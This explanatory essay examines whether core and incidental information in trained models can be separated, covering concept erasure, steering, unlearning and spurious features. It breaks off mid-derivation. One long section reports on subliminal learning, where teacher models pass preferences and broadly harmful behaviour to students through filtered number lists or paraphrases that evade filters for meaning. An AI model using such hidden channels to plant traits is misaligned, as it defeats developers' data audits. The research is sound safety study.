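# Can a split between core semantics and incidental detail justify targeted interventions on models

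## The argument for changing one part of a model

A targeted intervention changes a trained machine-learning model, the data it receives or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and aims to alter one kind of information while leaving the rest alone. Companies and researchers use such interventions to hide a person's sex or race from a model, to remove text it has memorised, or to stop it relying on misleading cues. These uses share the assumption that the information the task needs is in a different place from the information the owner wants to remove, so that a person can change one without affecting the other.

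A recruiter might want a system that sorts short professional biographies by occupation. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the standard test case in *Bias in Bios*, using 397,340 English biographies from the web that covered 28 occupations. They removed each biography's opening sentence, which names the job, and trained classifiers to predict the job from the rest. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier, which uses only which words occur, correctly labelled 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. When the researchers removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

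The owner of such a system has good reason to want to remove information about gender and keep information about profession. Profession is the core information here, meaning what the stated task needs, and gender is incidental. Gender is also a spurious feature, because it helps predict the job in these data but would stop helping wherever hiring patterns were different.

### Representations, directions and components

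A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, turns that list into another at the next layer, and so on until the last list gives the answer. The list at a given layer is the input's representation, and its numbers are activations. Each list has 768 numbers in BERT, an older language model that much of this research uses, and 4,096 in DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

Suppose two numbers describe a biography. The first measures how medical it sounds, and the second measures how closely its wording resembles that of women's biographies, with negative values for men's. A biography at (5, 3) sounds heavily medical and reads like a woman's. On graph paper, this biography is a vector, which can be drawn as a point or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is the way an arrow points, regardless of its length, and the gender direction here is straight up. A subspace is everything one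 can reach by combining a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and more can give higher-dimensional spaces.

A projection flattens the space along some directions and keeps the others, as a shadow at noon keeps a person's position on the ground but loses their height. Projecting out the gender direction sets the gender number to zero. The biography at (5, 3) moves to (5, 0), and its medical number stays the same.

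A component is any identifiable part of the network, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that passes information between words), a subnetwork, or a direction in the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how each list becomes the next. Any picture is a sum of light-and-dark patterns, some finer than others, and a frequency band is the part of the picture made up of patterns within one range of fineness. In the portrait on a CV, the low frequencies carry the outline of the head and shoulders, and the high frequencies carry the texture of hair and cloth.

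### Four families of intervention and their common origin

Filtering acts on the input. A low-pass filter removes an image's high frequencies, which blurs it slightly. This is meant to remove noise or an attacker's invisible tampering while preserving the object.

Concept erasure removes information about an attribute, such as gender, from a model's representations. A researcher finds the directions that reveal the attribute and removes them from every vector, so that later computations cannot use it. For some methods, it has been proved that no linear classifier, which predicts from a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can then predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

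Unlearning usually changes a model's weights. The developer trains or edits a finished model to remove what it learned from one body of data, the forget set, while preserving its performance on another, the retain set. The forget set might be the biographies of people who have withdrawn their consent.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. It adds a steering vector, typically the difference between the average activations on two contrasting groups of texts, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, discuss this alongside two related methods. Ablation subtracts the part of an activation along that vector's direction, and affine editing sets that part to a chosen value, such as the midpoint between the averages for men and women.

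Much of this argument goes back to Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), who studied word embeddings in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Word embeddings give each word its own vector, in this case 300 numbers learned from Google News. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. When they placed occupations on the axis from "she" to "he", "homemaker" and "nurse" were at the "she" end and "maestro" and "skipper" at the "he" end. They then zeroed the gender component of words that ought to be neutral, such as "receptionist", while keeping the link between "queen" and "female", and checked that the embedding could still solve analogies. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear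 Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) traces the linear subspace hypothesis to this work. The hypothesis holds that concepts occupy linear subspaces of a model's representations.

Image researchers reached a similar idea in a different way. After learning that tiny changes to pixels could make a classifier mislabel a photograph, several groups tried blurring and compressing images as a defence. They reasoned that the tampering was in the fine detail but the object's identity was not. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues gave the name "representation engineering" to reading and controlling large language models through directions in their activations.

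### Five premises

To get from "gender is beside the point" to "remove gender and keep the rest", the owner of the biography system needs five premises.

1. Distinction: there are two kinds of information here, and the owner can say which is which.
2. Separation: the two kinds sit in different places in the model.
3. Location: the owner can find the place where gender sits.
4. Selectivity: acting on that place changes gender and nothing else.
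5. Durability: the change lasts.

Any of them can fail on its own. The biographies cast doubt even on distinction, which looks the safest. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles, then drew a sample of 42,000 training biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. Classifiers still guessed the person's gender correctly 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers suggest that men and women may describe themselves differently or have different specialisms within the same occupation. If specialism is the reason, a phrase that reveals a physician's gender also describes that physician's work. An owner who defined gender information as "whatever predicts gender" could find all of it and remove it cleanly and permanently, but would also lose information about the person's job. Single words present the same problem. "Waitress"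 refers to a woman by definition and "nurse" only by stereotype, yet the label "gender" covers both.

Now suppose the owner knows exactly what counts as gender, but the model has mixed it with profession. On the graph paper, let women's biographies differ from men's along a slanted arrow, (0.6, 0.8), because the women in the data also work in medicine more often. Projecting out that arrow sends the biographies at (5, 3) and (2, −1) to the same point, (1.76, −1.32). The first was far more medical than the second, but after the edit no later layer can distinguish them. The guarantees in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) assume that the concept to erase is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Where the two are entangled, it is impossible to erase the concept perfectly and preserve the rest perfectly. Entanglement also occurs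 in concepts unrelated to gender. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five open Llama and Qwen models for weight directions specific to safety, and found that the directions that amplified safe behaviour also amplified useful behaviour.

A model might represent gender in a separate part, and its owner might still fail to find that part. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word vectors that Bolukbasi's method had altered to reduce gender bias. They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender lean in the original vectors, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict the direction of that lean, and tested it on the other 4,000. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with about 98% on the original vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".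 They concluded that the he–she direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

A better search does help. In *Null It Out* (2020), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict gender from word vectors, projected out the direction it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated. With ten learned directions removed, a linear classifier predicted gender with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% when people had picked the ten directions by hand. So the earlier failure came partly from looking in the wrong places. But after 35 rounds, when the linear classifier was down to 49.3%, a small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, using information that a linear search could not find.

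Even after researchers locate a concept in a model, the way they remove it matters. Holstege and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between "professor" and "male" in the training biographies and compared three methods that erase the same gender directions. Once the correlation was strong, two established methods, LEACE and SAL, also removed a significant part of the signal for "professor". Their own method, SPLICE, uses an oblique projection that preserves the linear relation between representation and profession, and it kept more accuracy. Some of the damage therefore came from the erasure method and would have occurred even if gender and profession were encoded in distinct directions.

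The same researchers prove that all erasers that remove the same directions yield identical predictions if the final linear classifier is refitted afterwards with no penalty on large weights. The choice among them matters when later layers stay frozen, as they usually do in a language model. In Llama 2 7B, all three methods removed most of the effect of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". But SAL and SPLICE also changed the effect of factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". SAL reduced it by more than half, and SPLICE increased it by about half.

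Durability is whether a change to a model survives further training. Suppose the owner removes gender perfectly and passes the model to a recruitment firm, which fine-tunes it by training it further on the firm's own files. If most surgeons in those files are men, the new training pushes the model to use gender again. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) found that mitigating bias in a pre-trained language model may not help its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that curating the fine-tuning data is more promising. An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), found that the benefits of initial debiasing could survive a second, ordinary round of training on tasks that included predicting occupations from short biographies. Because the results are mixed, an owner cannot infer how the final model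 will behave from a test done before fine-tuning.

### What an imperfect split can still support

Together, the five premises would support the conclusion that an intervention can remove gender from a model and change nothing else. Few model owners need that much. A recruiter might gladly give up a few points of accuracy for a large cut in bias, and an imperfect split is enough for that, as long as someone has measured how much accuracy is lost.

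Researchers have measured this loss of accuracy several times on the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues reported in 2020 that their method roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often a BERT-based classifier identified their profession correctly, while overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The loss grows steeply as the last of the gender information is removed. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), by Antoine Saillenfest and Pirmin Lemberger, cutting the representation from 200 dimensions to 50 lowered accuracy on gender from 56.8% to 54.0% and on profession from 68.5% to 54.2%.

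The loss in accuracy on other tasks also depends on the model. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tracked accuracy on gender and profession throughout the erasure, using nonlinear classifiers to check for remaining gender information. When they used representations from DeepSeek and gave the eraser the profession labels, accuracy on gender fell to chance, with only a mild loss on profession. They read this as strong evidence that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a fixed link between gender and work in the world.

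The loss in accuracy also depends on the method used. On BERT representations, with gender accuracy near chance at about 56%, Simai and colleagues' method kept about 74% accuracy on profession. Obliviator, an earlier method, kept 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. At least thirteen points of the loss that had seemed to come from entanglement therefore came from the earlier method. A measured loss is only an upper bound on the unavoidable loss, so a better method may reduce it.

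In a test close to real use, Karvonen and Marks had language models screen CVs. Realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models also inferred race from a college affiliation. Deleting the race and gender directions left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers, so the researchers moved activations to the midpoint between groups instead. Bias fell below 2.5% in every setting. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by less than 0.5% for two of the model families and by between 1% and 3.7% for Gemma-3. The measured changes in interview rates and MMLU scores are enough for a decision about those models and those jobs, though they don't establish that race and gender are gone from the models.

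The owner still has to measure the right thing. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and that too little of it can give a false sense of protection. An average can mislead in the same way. *Null It Out* points out that a representation may hide gender across all the biographies together but still reveal it in the nurses' biographies.

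## What counts as core and what counts as incidental

Whether a piece of information is core or incidental depends on what the model is for. A speaker's voice is incidental to a transcription service but core to a bank that identifies callers by voice. Similarly, a memorised phone number is essential to a directory, though a grammar checker has no use for it.

What counts as core also depends on the conditions in which people will use the model. Suppose a model identifies birds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs are in front of water. With the same training photographs, the water is good evidence if people only give the model photographs of birds in their usual habitats, but a spurious feature if they also give it photographs of birds in zoos and on rooftops.

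### Shape, texture and colour in three kinds of image

Researchers can misjudge which information a model uses, let alone which information it should use. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The networks classified the pictures mostly by texture, while people classified them mostly by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased towards texture.

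Burgert, Stoll and colleagues found several faults in this test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). The textures also carried colour and bits of outline, so a model that appeared to choose texture could have been responding to those instead. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. More generally, when a test makes two cues compete, the more prominent one can determine the model's answer even if the model would do just as well without it.

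Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Because the image contains no second object, a fall in accuracy reflects the model's dependence on the weakened cue.

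They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and showed each one to people for a fifth of a second. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
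| CLIP, trained on images and text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The older network depended mostly on local shape, and better training removed much of that dependence. The comparison between shape and texture is not quite fair, because by the researchers' measures the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have done more damage. But another of their experiments supports the same ranking. When they suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

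The comparison between kinds of image is less open to this objection, because the researchers applied the same changes to all of them. They trained the same type of network on five sets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. For networks trained on everyday photographs, removing shape reduced performance most and removing texture hardly reduced it. Removing colour caused a large drop in performance on most of the medical sets. Networks for aerial and satellite images depended heavily on texture and also on colour, probably because surface patterns distinguish a field from a housing estate better than outlines do.

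Smoothing texture out of satellite images because it seemed incidental in everyday photographs would destroy information that the task needs. In medicine, the results show that the networks used colour, but the colour of a tissue sample can come from a disease or from the way a laboratory stained it. Removing colour lowers accuracy on images from the same source in either case, so the test cannot distinguish a useful sign of disease from a misleading sign of where the sample was prepared.

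### Whether labels can pick out the core features

*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether core features predict the right answer better than spurious ones, while developing a way to control which kinds of evidence a model uses. It used one dataset of film posters and plot summaries labelled by genre, and two datasets of actors expressing emotions. Annotations marked features as core or spurious. For film genre, what happens in the plot is mostly core, while many aspects of a poster's appearance are spurious.

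For each label, such as a genre, the researchers counted how often each group of features occurred and averaged the counts into a vector. They then measured how far apart the vectors for different labels were, using all the features, only the core ones or only the spurious ones. Core and spurious features separated the labels about equally well on a measure that compares the vectors as probability distributions, and the spurious ones sometimes did better. Core features did slightly but consistently better on ordinary geometric distance.

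These are counts of annotated features, so the result does not measure how well a network could separate the original images or recordings. It does show why a model trained only on features and labels may not favor the core ones, since a label marks a film as horror without recording whether the plot or the dark poster is the reason. Chung and colleagues could compare the two kinds of feature only because the annotations had already sorted them. Image classifiers can also use fine patterns that people barely notice, and an annotator would not know what to mark in those cases.

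### A core direction that no fast method can find

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They look for invariant directions, whose relation to the right answer is the same in every environment. They prove that, if a certain assumption about computational difficulty is true, the data can contain enough information to identify such a direction even though no fast algorithm can find it. Fast here means running in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube.

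Imagine two hospitals that record a thousand measurements for every patient. An illness depends on an unknown weighted combination of a few of these measurements. Each hospital also records the patient's bill, which depends on the diagnosis. The weighted combination is core, and the bill is spurious because the two hospitals charge differently.

Zhou and colleagues' proof assumes that there are data of this kind, without the bill, for which a score estimated from a moderate number of patients is clearly highest at the right combination. It also assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can get close to that combination on these data. Problems such as planted clique, in which a solver has to find a small group of mutual friends hidden in a large random network, motivate the assumption. Zhou and colleagues do not derive it from planted clique, so their result depends on a separate unproved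 assumption.

They then add the bill. For a patient with outcome Y in environment e, it equals μₑY plus random noise, where μₑ differs between environments. They give every candidate direction V the score

S(V) = A(V) − λT(V).

A(V) measures how well the direction predicts the outcome. T(V) measures how much its covariance with the outcome (how strongly the two vary together) differs between environments, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The bill predicts the outcome, but its covariance differs between the hospitals, so a large enough λ rules it out. Many other directions are stable but predict nothing. The right combination is both stable and predictive, and it gets the highest score.

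With unlimited computing power, one could try a fine grid of directions and keep the best. This requires only a polynomial number of patients, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If a fast algorithm could get close to the right direction, deleting the bill's entry from its answer would leave a vector close to the hidden combination. That would quickly solve a problem that the researchers assumed no fast algorithm can solve, so if their assumption is true, no such algorithm exists. The argument works with as few as two environments.

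The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In this construction, the bill is easy to spot and quick to delete because its covariance with the outcome changes between hospitals. Finding the core direction among the many that are merely irrelevant remains hard. An owner who wants to keep the core and discard everything else has to find that direction, but may not need to if the goal is only to remove a known kind of spurious information.

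The result is also about the worst case. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which fast methods succeed, such as when the correlations of spurious features visibly change between environments but those of core features do not.

### What settles the matter

Zhou and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with linear relations and normally distributed noise, that no amount of data can identify the invariant directions if the spurious features relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment. If both hospitals charged alike, for example, data from more patients would not help. When the environments do differ, the number of examples needed from each falls with the square of the difference, as long as the differences affect every spurious direction. Doubling the difference cuts the number needed to a quarter, so data from two very different hospitals can be more useful than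 data from ten similar ones.

Human knowledge can replace much of this data. Zhou and colleagues used images of handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but not reliably in the test. With 500 training images, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on the test, and invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for stable relations across environments, reached 72%. Making the images grey, which required knowing in advance that colour was irrelevant, gave 82%. The advantage was smaller with 2,000 images, where the three figures were 90%, 91% and 93%.

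Group labels also help. Zhou and colleagues tested classifiers on birds photographed against land or water, and measured accuracy on the group, or combination of bird and background, that each classifier handled worst. When bird and background were strongly linked in the training data, ordinary training reached 68% on that group and invariant risk minimisation reached 74%. A method that uses group labels and concentrates on the worst group reached 79%. When the researchers removed the link from the training data, ordinary training alone reached 84%, higher than any of these methods had reached with the link present. They present the improvement as a benefit of more diverse environments, but the misleading cue was also weaker, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

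People still have to decide which environments to sample, which groups to label and which features to delete. The owner of the biography classifier could collect biographies from countries that differ in the share of surgeons who are women, and treat the features that predict "surgeon" in every country as core. Phrases about a surgeon's specialism could pass this test and still reveal gender, so the owner would have to decide whether the task needs them.

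### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

Environments, labels and human judgement all help classify features as core or incidental when a person can notice those features. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from training data in which a reader would find no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

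*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher uses a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, to tell one copy of a language model that it loves cats. The researcher asks this copy, the teacher, to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. Another copy, the student, then trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt. Finally, the researcher asks the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

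Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that in the original experiments, students of a teacher that favoured owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Cloud's team also trained teachers to behave in broadly harmful ways. Students picked up this behaviour from number lists too, even after the team had removed numbers with negative associations.

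The effect depends on the student as well as the data, so training on the same file of numbers can make one model prefer owls and have almost no effect on another's preference for them. Cloud and colleagues found that a student did not learn the trait if it started from a different base model, meaning the model as it was before this training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later reported transfer between different base models, but it was weak.

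A likely reason is that a model uses the same weights for numbers and for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence for this from other researchers. Making "owl" more probable in one model also made the number "087" more probable, and giving the model "087" could make it favour owls. A teacher model that favours owls will write slightly different numbers from one that doesn't. A student model with the same internal connections can learn to imitate those numbers partly by shifting towards owls.

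Simon Schrodi and colleagues identified which parts of the lists matter for the transfer. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. At most points in a list, teachers with different favourite animals would write the same next token. The researchers call the few tokens where the teachers would differ divergence tokens. When the researchers excluded these from training, most of the transfer disappeared. A filter could therefore remove the trait in principle, but it would have to compare what different teachers would have written, because reading the numbers for their meaning would not show which tokens to remove.

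### Sentences with a fixed meaning

Number lists are unusual training data. Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary language instead and tried to hold its meaning constant. They wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, then told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and paraphrase the sentences faithfully. A second language model scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The researchers dropped any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words linked to the animal. They then trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another student on paraphrases from a teacher given no favourite animal.

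The results varied greatly between animals. The dolphin teacher's student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student, and the eagle teacher's student chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were small, at 2.6 and 2.1 points. The preference for owls had transferred strongly through numbers, but here the difference of 3.6 points was not statistically significant.

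The researchers then gave the dolphin and eagle teachers sentences to paraphrase that insulted their favourite animals, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The students still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points and eagles by 12.8. Insulting sentences paraphrased by a teacher with no favourite produced no significant change, so exposure to text about the animals does not explain the result.

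Some difference in meaning may have survived the checks. No human verified the paraphrases, although a second language model rejected only about 1% to 2% of those the first had accepted. The experiment also used only one model, as both teacher and student. Still, if a faint difference in meaning were driving the effect, hundreds of insults about dolphins should have weakened it, and they barely did.

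### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Nief and colleagues argued in 2026 that subliminal learning is mostly a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training technique that keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a compact correction to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions it can use in each weight matrix. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. They found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, rose to a peak and then fell as rank increased, and that it vanished under full fine-tuning. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64.

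They also found that the effect depended on the wording around the question. One student was trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, which includes the name "Qwen". With that prompt, 50.4% of its answers contained "wolf". With an empty system prompt, 12.9% did, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. When the researchers applied the learned correction only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained for the animals they tested.

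In November 2026, Feng and colleagues corrected the claim about rank. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each rank because the best value differs between ranks. The rise and fall in transfer disappeared, and transfer was instead strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

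LoRA was not essential either. When Feng and colleagues penalized large changes to the weights, high-rank students that had barely acquired the preference acquired it about as strongly as a rank-8 student, or more so. More data had a similar effect, provided the examples were new rather than repeated. Full fine-tuning also transferred the trait, but required orders of magnitude more lists than training at rank 2.

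Low rank, weight penalties and extra data are all forms of regularisation, which limits how freely a model can fit its training examples. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that regularisation favours simpler solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to match the teacher's numbers than memorising them. Whether or not they are right, a developer who chooses a light form of training to prevent unexpected changes would, in this case, make the unexpected change larger. The correction concerns rank, so it does not affect the evidence that the effect depends on the surrounding prompt. A student that seems unaffected under one prompt may show the trait under another.

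### Traits that spread to other traits and to images

A test for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what the student learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with many different favourite colours, animals and cities, and measured how much more likely each answer became. Training on data from a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald".

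In 678 of 900 such tests (75%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Each test had 30 candidates, so random gains would have put another trait ahead about 97% of the time. The teacher's own trait came first much more often than chance would predict. The stronger evidence for spread is that in all 30 experimental conditions, traits from the teacher's own group, such as shades of the same colour, gained more on average than unrelated ones.

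In one case, the teacher's favourite colour was vermilion. The student's typical probability of answering "red" started very low, but by the end of training it was about 54,000 times that of a comparison student. The ratio for "vermilion" was about 1.2, so an auditor who checked only for that answer would have found almost nothing.

Amjith and colleagues showed that the effect also reaches images. They trained students on number lists using Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both text and images. Although the part of the model that first processes images did not change, the representations of unrelated images moved towards those of images of the teacher's trait in 53 of 56 students.

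The researchers then used the students to interpret text prompts for an image generator. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", a student of a cat-loving teacher raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points. The students' representations had also shifted towards colours, patterns and art styles, but these hardly appeared more often in the pictures, if at all, so a change inside a model does not always show in its output.

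The students also seemed to learn the topic more reliably than the attitude towards it. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 39% for students of a cat-hating teacher and 8% for the original model. But attitude made a large difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and in 3% when the teacher hated it.

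### What a filter for meaning leaves behind

In all these experiments, the researchers could easily distinguish core from incidental information. A preference for cats is plainly incidental to continuing a list of numbers. But the distinction is between two things a model can learn, and a filter can act only on the data. Removing every example that a reader would recognise as being about cats may still leave statistical traces that a particular model can turn into a preference for them.

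This conclusion is narrow because most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences, data written by a model, and student models that share the teacher's base model. The size of the effect also varies widely. The conclusion gives no reason to stop filtering out dangerous or private text, but a developer who has filtered a dataset by meaning can't conclude that a model trained on it has learned nothing about the excluded subject.

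As another check, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Amjith and colleagues instead examined the student, calculating which words the changes in its weights made more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the generated images.

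## What it means for two kinds of information to be separate

Once an owner has decided that profession is core and gender is incidental, the next premise is that the two are in different places in the model. "Different places" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. Statistical independence: in the data, knowing a person's gender tells you nothing about their profession.
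2. Linear decodability from different directions: one weighted sum of the representation's entries gives profession, another gives gender, and neither sum changes when only the other kind of information changes.
3. Orthogonality: the direction along which profession varies is at right angles to the direction along which gender varies.
4. Disjoint components: no neuron, attention head or other component carries both.
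5. Causal independence: changing the gender information inside the model leaves its behaviour about profession as it was.

### Four cases that pull the senses apart

Suppose a layer holds a single number. Feature A raises it, feature B lowers it, and the two features occur independently. They are separate only in the data. Any weighted sum of one number is a multiple of that number, so weighted sums can't be used to measure A and B separately. The two features have opposite directions and share one component. Raising the number to weaken B therefore also strengthens A.

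In a layer with two numbers, "cat" might point along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are far from perpendicular, but a readout with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and one with weights (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses a similar pair to show that linear readouts can recover features perfectly even when their directions aren't perpendicular.

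Two features can have orthogonal directions without using separate neurons. If each feature starts with its own neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation restores the original arrangement.

In the final example, profession and gender each have their own neuron, and the next layer adds the two together to choose which job to recommend. The two features are decodable, orthogonal and in disjoint components, yet changing the gender neuron changes the recommended job. In the table, "either" means that both outcomes are possible.

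| | Independent in the data | Decodable from different directions | Orthogonal | Disjoint components | Causally independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ends of one axis | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Slanted arrows | Either | Yes | No | No | Either |
| Rotated arrows | Either | Yes | Yes | No | Either |
| Own neurons, combined later | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two of the five senses, at least one row has a "yes" for one and a "no" for the other.

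Something like the last row occurs in trained language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and ran them through two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Linear classifiers accurately predicted each concept from the models' activations, and a classifier for one concept did no better than chance at predicting the others. They also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a long list of features with only a few active at once. Most of these features each tracked only one concept.

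They then strengthened the feature that best tracked each concept and measured the result with a classifier on the model's last layer, as a proxy for its output. In every setup, the target concept changed less on average than the other concepts combined, with ratios from 0.25 to 0.84. Since there were several other concepts, they may each have changed less than the target.

Strengthening two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interact, even though each one changed concepts it was not meant to change. The sentences were simple and artificial, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary text. But it shows that an owner has to test causal independence by changing one kind of information and watching what the model does, because inspecting directions or components can't establish it.

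### Why a right angle depends on the units

Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero. The usual inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it depends on the units of each entry. Whitening transforms the data so that every entry has the same variance and no two entries are correlated.

Suppose the medical number in the biographies has a standard deviation of 2, the gender number has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Whitening then halves the medical number. The arrows (2, 1) and (2, −1) start about 53 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.6. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The arrows (2, 1) and (−1, 2) start at right angles and end up about 59 degrees apart.

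Whitening loses no information here, because doubling the medical number restores the original, and an ordinary linear classifier can do equally well in either set of units. Whether two directions are at right angles therefore depends on both the representation and the choice of inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about the claim that concepts are directions, treating it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

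One proposal is to use a causal inner product, which aims to make concepts orthogonal when they are causally separable, meaning that one can vary without the other. For example, a word's language can vary without its gender. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes how to compute it by whitening the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next words, then taking the usual inner product.

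*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses in using orthogonality as evidence of separation. The supporting theory covers only a model's last layer, and whitening can make even random vectors nearly orthogonal. Even without whitening, random vectors in a wide layer are close to orthogonal. In DeepSeek-LLM-7B, where each vector has 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. A near-right angle between the directions for gender and profession is therefore weak evidence of separation unless it is much closer to 90 degrees than chance would make it.

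A large overlap is more informative. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measured the ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio averaged 0.94 in the representations of standard image networks, so the concepts pointed in almost the same direction. Adding a layer that whitened the representation and aligned its axes with the concepts lowered the ratio to 0.35.

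The choice of units also affects erasure. SPLICE and LEACE, two of the methods compared earlier on the biographies, can give different results even when the directions linked to gender and profession are at right angles. Holstege and colleagues show that the two methods give the same result only if those directions are at right angles after whitening.

### The statistical limit on full erasure

Gender and profession are rarely independent in real data, which limits what any eraser can do. Let Y be profession, Z gender and R the representation after erasure. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. For example, the answer to a balanced yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is the part of H(Y) that disappears once you learn Z, and H(Y|Z) is the part that remains.

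Full erasure means that R carries no information about Z, so I(R;Z) = 0. Then

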